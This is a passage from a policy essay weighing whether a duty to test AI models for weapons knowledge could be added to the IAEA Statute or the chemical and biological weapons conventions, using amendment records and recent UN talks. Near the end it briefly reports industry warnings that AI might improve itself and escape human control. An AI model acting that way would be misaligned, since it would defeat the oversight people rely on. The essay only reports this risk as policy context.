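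Those figures are based on the assumption that the sponsors would go ahead without consensus, which the parties have never done. They also don't show which 95 states would accept. If the United States stayed out, the duty would not bind the government with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If China stayed out too, the amendment would cover few of the companies that build the most capable models.

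It might still have some effect, because the 95 states could require tests for any model that a company sells on their territory, wherever the company trained it. Ports already apply a treaty's pollution rules to ships from countries outside the treaty in much the same way. This would work less well for models that anyone can download, because a state cannot easily keep out a file that is freely available elsewhere.

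| | IAEA Statute | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely result while the United States is opposed | Sponsors do not force a vote, or acceptance stalls | Defeated at the Amendment Conference | No agreed text at a review conference; if sponsors go ahead anyway, an amendment without the main AI powers |
| Years from proposal to entry into force if the United States and China both support it | 5 to 15 | At least 5, with no clear upper limit | 4 to 12 |
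| Who would then be bound | All 182 members | All 193 parties | The parties that accept |

The ranges are rough. The lower figures apply only if other governments have as much reason to accept an AI amendment as they had to accept the Kigali Amendment. That would probably require money for poorer countries or a penalty for staying out.

### The pessimistic argument, step by step

The case for expecting failure from the record alone runs as follows:

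1. Parties rarely amend these treaties.
2. When they do adopt an amendment, governments accept it slowly.
3. No amendment to any of the three has added a new subject or imposed a substantial new duty on states.
4. An AI amendment would do both.
5. It would therefore probably fail, or arrive too late to matter.

The fourth step is true of the testing duty by construction. The evidence for the first three is uneven.

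Amendments are rare. By December 2026 the three treaties had been in force for a combined total of about 150 years, and only three amendments had taken effect, all to the IAEA Statute and none since 1989. But in the Agency's early decades, its members did not regard amendment as exceptional. According to Mayhew, Pakistan argued in 1978 that another was due because the first had come four years after the Agency's founding, the second nine years later, and eight more years had now passed. Diplomats then spent two decades looking for a text that nearly everyone could support. They went on consulting even after Senegal reminded them that members had adopted the 1970 amendment by a vote.

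There may also be few amendments because few governments wanted them. Members of the IAEA and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention could often make the changes they needed in other ways. In other cases governments wanted a change but had reason to expect an amendment to fail, as with the 2018 decision to have the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart by counting amendments, and only the cases where governments expected failure are a reason for pessimism about an AI amendment.

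The record more strongly supports the prediction that states would be slow to accept an AI amendment. The Board amendments that took effect did so between 16 months and a little over five years after adoption, and the 1999 amendment is still not in force. Those periods exclude earlier negotiations, and members had already argued about adding seats for 22 years when they adopted the 1999 amendment, so that effort is now almost half a century old. Each new attempt becomes harder as the Agency's membership grows.

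The 1999 amendment is nevertheless a weak basis for predicting what would happen to a security measure. Its slow progress, like that of the budget amendment, suggests that governments neglect changes that matter little to them. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a duty they fear or badly want. The amendment on nuclear material, which eventually entered into force, is closer to a security measure.

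No party appears to have formally proposed adding a new subject, so the record provides no failure rate for such proposals. Iran's 1996 proposal would only have made explicit a ban that most parties thought they already had.

The absence of amendments on new subjects proves little about the chance of one in future. If each treaty had a constant 2 per cent chance per year of gaining such an amendment, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in the treaties' combined 150 years. Statisticians usually start to reject an assumption at that level, so the record is just about compatible with a yearly chance of 2 per cent, or about 18 per cent over ten years for each treaty. The true figure may be far lower. The declared opposition of the United States, which is separate from the record, makes the outlook for an AI amendment now worse than the 18 per cent figure implies.

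### A recent attempt in another treaty

Governments have just tried to add limits on AI to a different weapons treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons through a series of protocols. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its review conference ended without an agreement to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that delegates from more than 120 states attended, that the UN Secretary-General urged them to act, and that the United States and Russia resisted most strongly.

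This is better evidence about AI than anything in the history of the IAEA Board, because it was a real attempt on a closely related subject. But a testing duty would probably be easier to agree on than this evidence suggests. Armies already use autonomous weapons, especially drones, and would have to give something up. No government openly wants the public to have a chatbot that explains how to make nerve agents, and the largest American developers already test for such knowledge voluntarily.

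The same convention succeeded in 1995, when its parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The protocol entered into force in less than three years. The United States had changed its policy on such lasers shortly before the final negotiations. The treaty and the consensus rule were the same in both cases, so the positions of the main military powers probably explain the different outcomes.

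### Why an AI amendment might do better

Supporters of an amendment can point out that AI gets far more attention than the size of the IAEA Board. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that AI came up throughout the UN's high-level week in September. Attention helps against neglect, the main problem for the budget amendment, because a foreign minister who has promised action on AI has a reason to find time in parliament for ratification.

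But attention also attracts opponents. Governments let most technical shipping rules through, but not the one that would have put a price on carbon. UN member states now have views on AI, and they split 79 to 57 in a November vote.

Agreement between the great powers would matter more. Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the 1961 amendment within ten months, and it entered into force faster than any other. If Washington and Beijing jointly backed a testing duty, many smaller states would follow and the threat of a veto would shrink. Joint backing looks unlikely for now, since Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving apart.

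Even if the two governments did agree, they might not want an amendment. Each could order its own companies to run the tests, and a two-page agreement between them would cover most of the leading developers within weeks. They would need the other hundred or so governments only to stop developers from moving elsewhere or to cover developers in other countries. An amendment is therefore more likely to follow a deal between the two than to lead to one.

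A crisis could change governments' minds quickly. If a terrorist group used an AI model to make a pathogen that killed thousands of people, few governments would want to defend the right to release untested models, and the American position might reverse within a month.

Past crises suggest that governments would choose something faster than an amendment. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, IAEA members left the Statute unchanged and negotiated a new treaty requiring states to give early warning of nuclear accidents. It needed the consent of only three states and was in force by the end of October, six months after the explosion. The poisonings in Salisbury led to a change in an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention within about two years, and the COVID-19 pandemic led to amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect more than five years after it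 began. In each case governments used a procedure that did not depend on many ratifications.

### The risk to the existing bans

Some diplomats would oppose an AI amendment even if they favoured testing, because they fear reopening a treaty that works. Delegates raised this worry about Iran's proposal in 1996. Both weapons conventions let any party reject a weaker ban, so the worry is more justified at the IAEA, where two thirds of the members can change the Statute for everyone.

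A failed amendment could also do damage, as Iran's proposal might have. Governments that favour testing can now argue that the duty to "prevent" the development of biological weapons already requires it. If too few parties accepted an amendment requiring testing, opponents could answer that the parties had considered such a duty and declined it.

Sponsors could reduce this risk by stating in the proposal that it only spells out an existing duty, and by asking a review conference to record that view before states start accepting the amendment. But opponents would have to agree to the statement, and a government that rejects the duty has little reason to do so.

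Governments could also tie the amendment to their other demands, as they tied the expansion of the IAEA Board to Israel's place in an area group. At a conference on AI and biological weapons, developing countries could reasonably ask for access to AI tools and an end to export controls, and Western governments would resist. This dispute might prevent the testing duty from being adopted, though the existing bans would remain in force.

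### How long governments can afford to wait

AI develops much faster than governments have accepted amendments. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In September 2026, less than four years later, Xinhua reported that several American AI industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, warning that AI might begin to improve itself and that people could lose control of it.

If the IAEA's members had adopted a testing duty on the day ChatGPT came out, and it had moved as fast as the 1961 amendment, it would have taken effect in the spring of 2024. At the pace of the uncontroversial amendment for China's seat, it would take effect in early 2028, and at the pace of the nuclear material amendment, in the autumn of 2033.

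An amendment that listed particular tests or kinds of model would probably be obsolete before it bound anyone. Broader wording would last longer. The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose rather than technique, and a testing duty could similarly depend on how dangerous a model is and leave the details to a technical body. But companies could still release dangerous models while governments were ratifying the amendment.

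States can partly get around the delay by applying an amendment before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the negotiating states agree. China took its new seat on the IAEA Board five years before the amendment providing for it took effect. Governments that wanted AI models tested could start at once under their own laws and use the amendment to bring in other governments. But the reluctant governments, for which an amendment would make the most difference, would have no obligation in the meantime.
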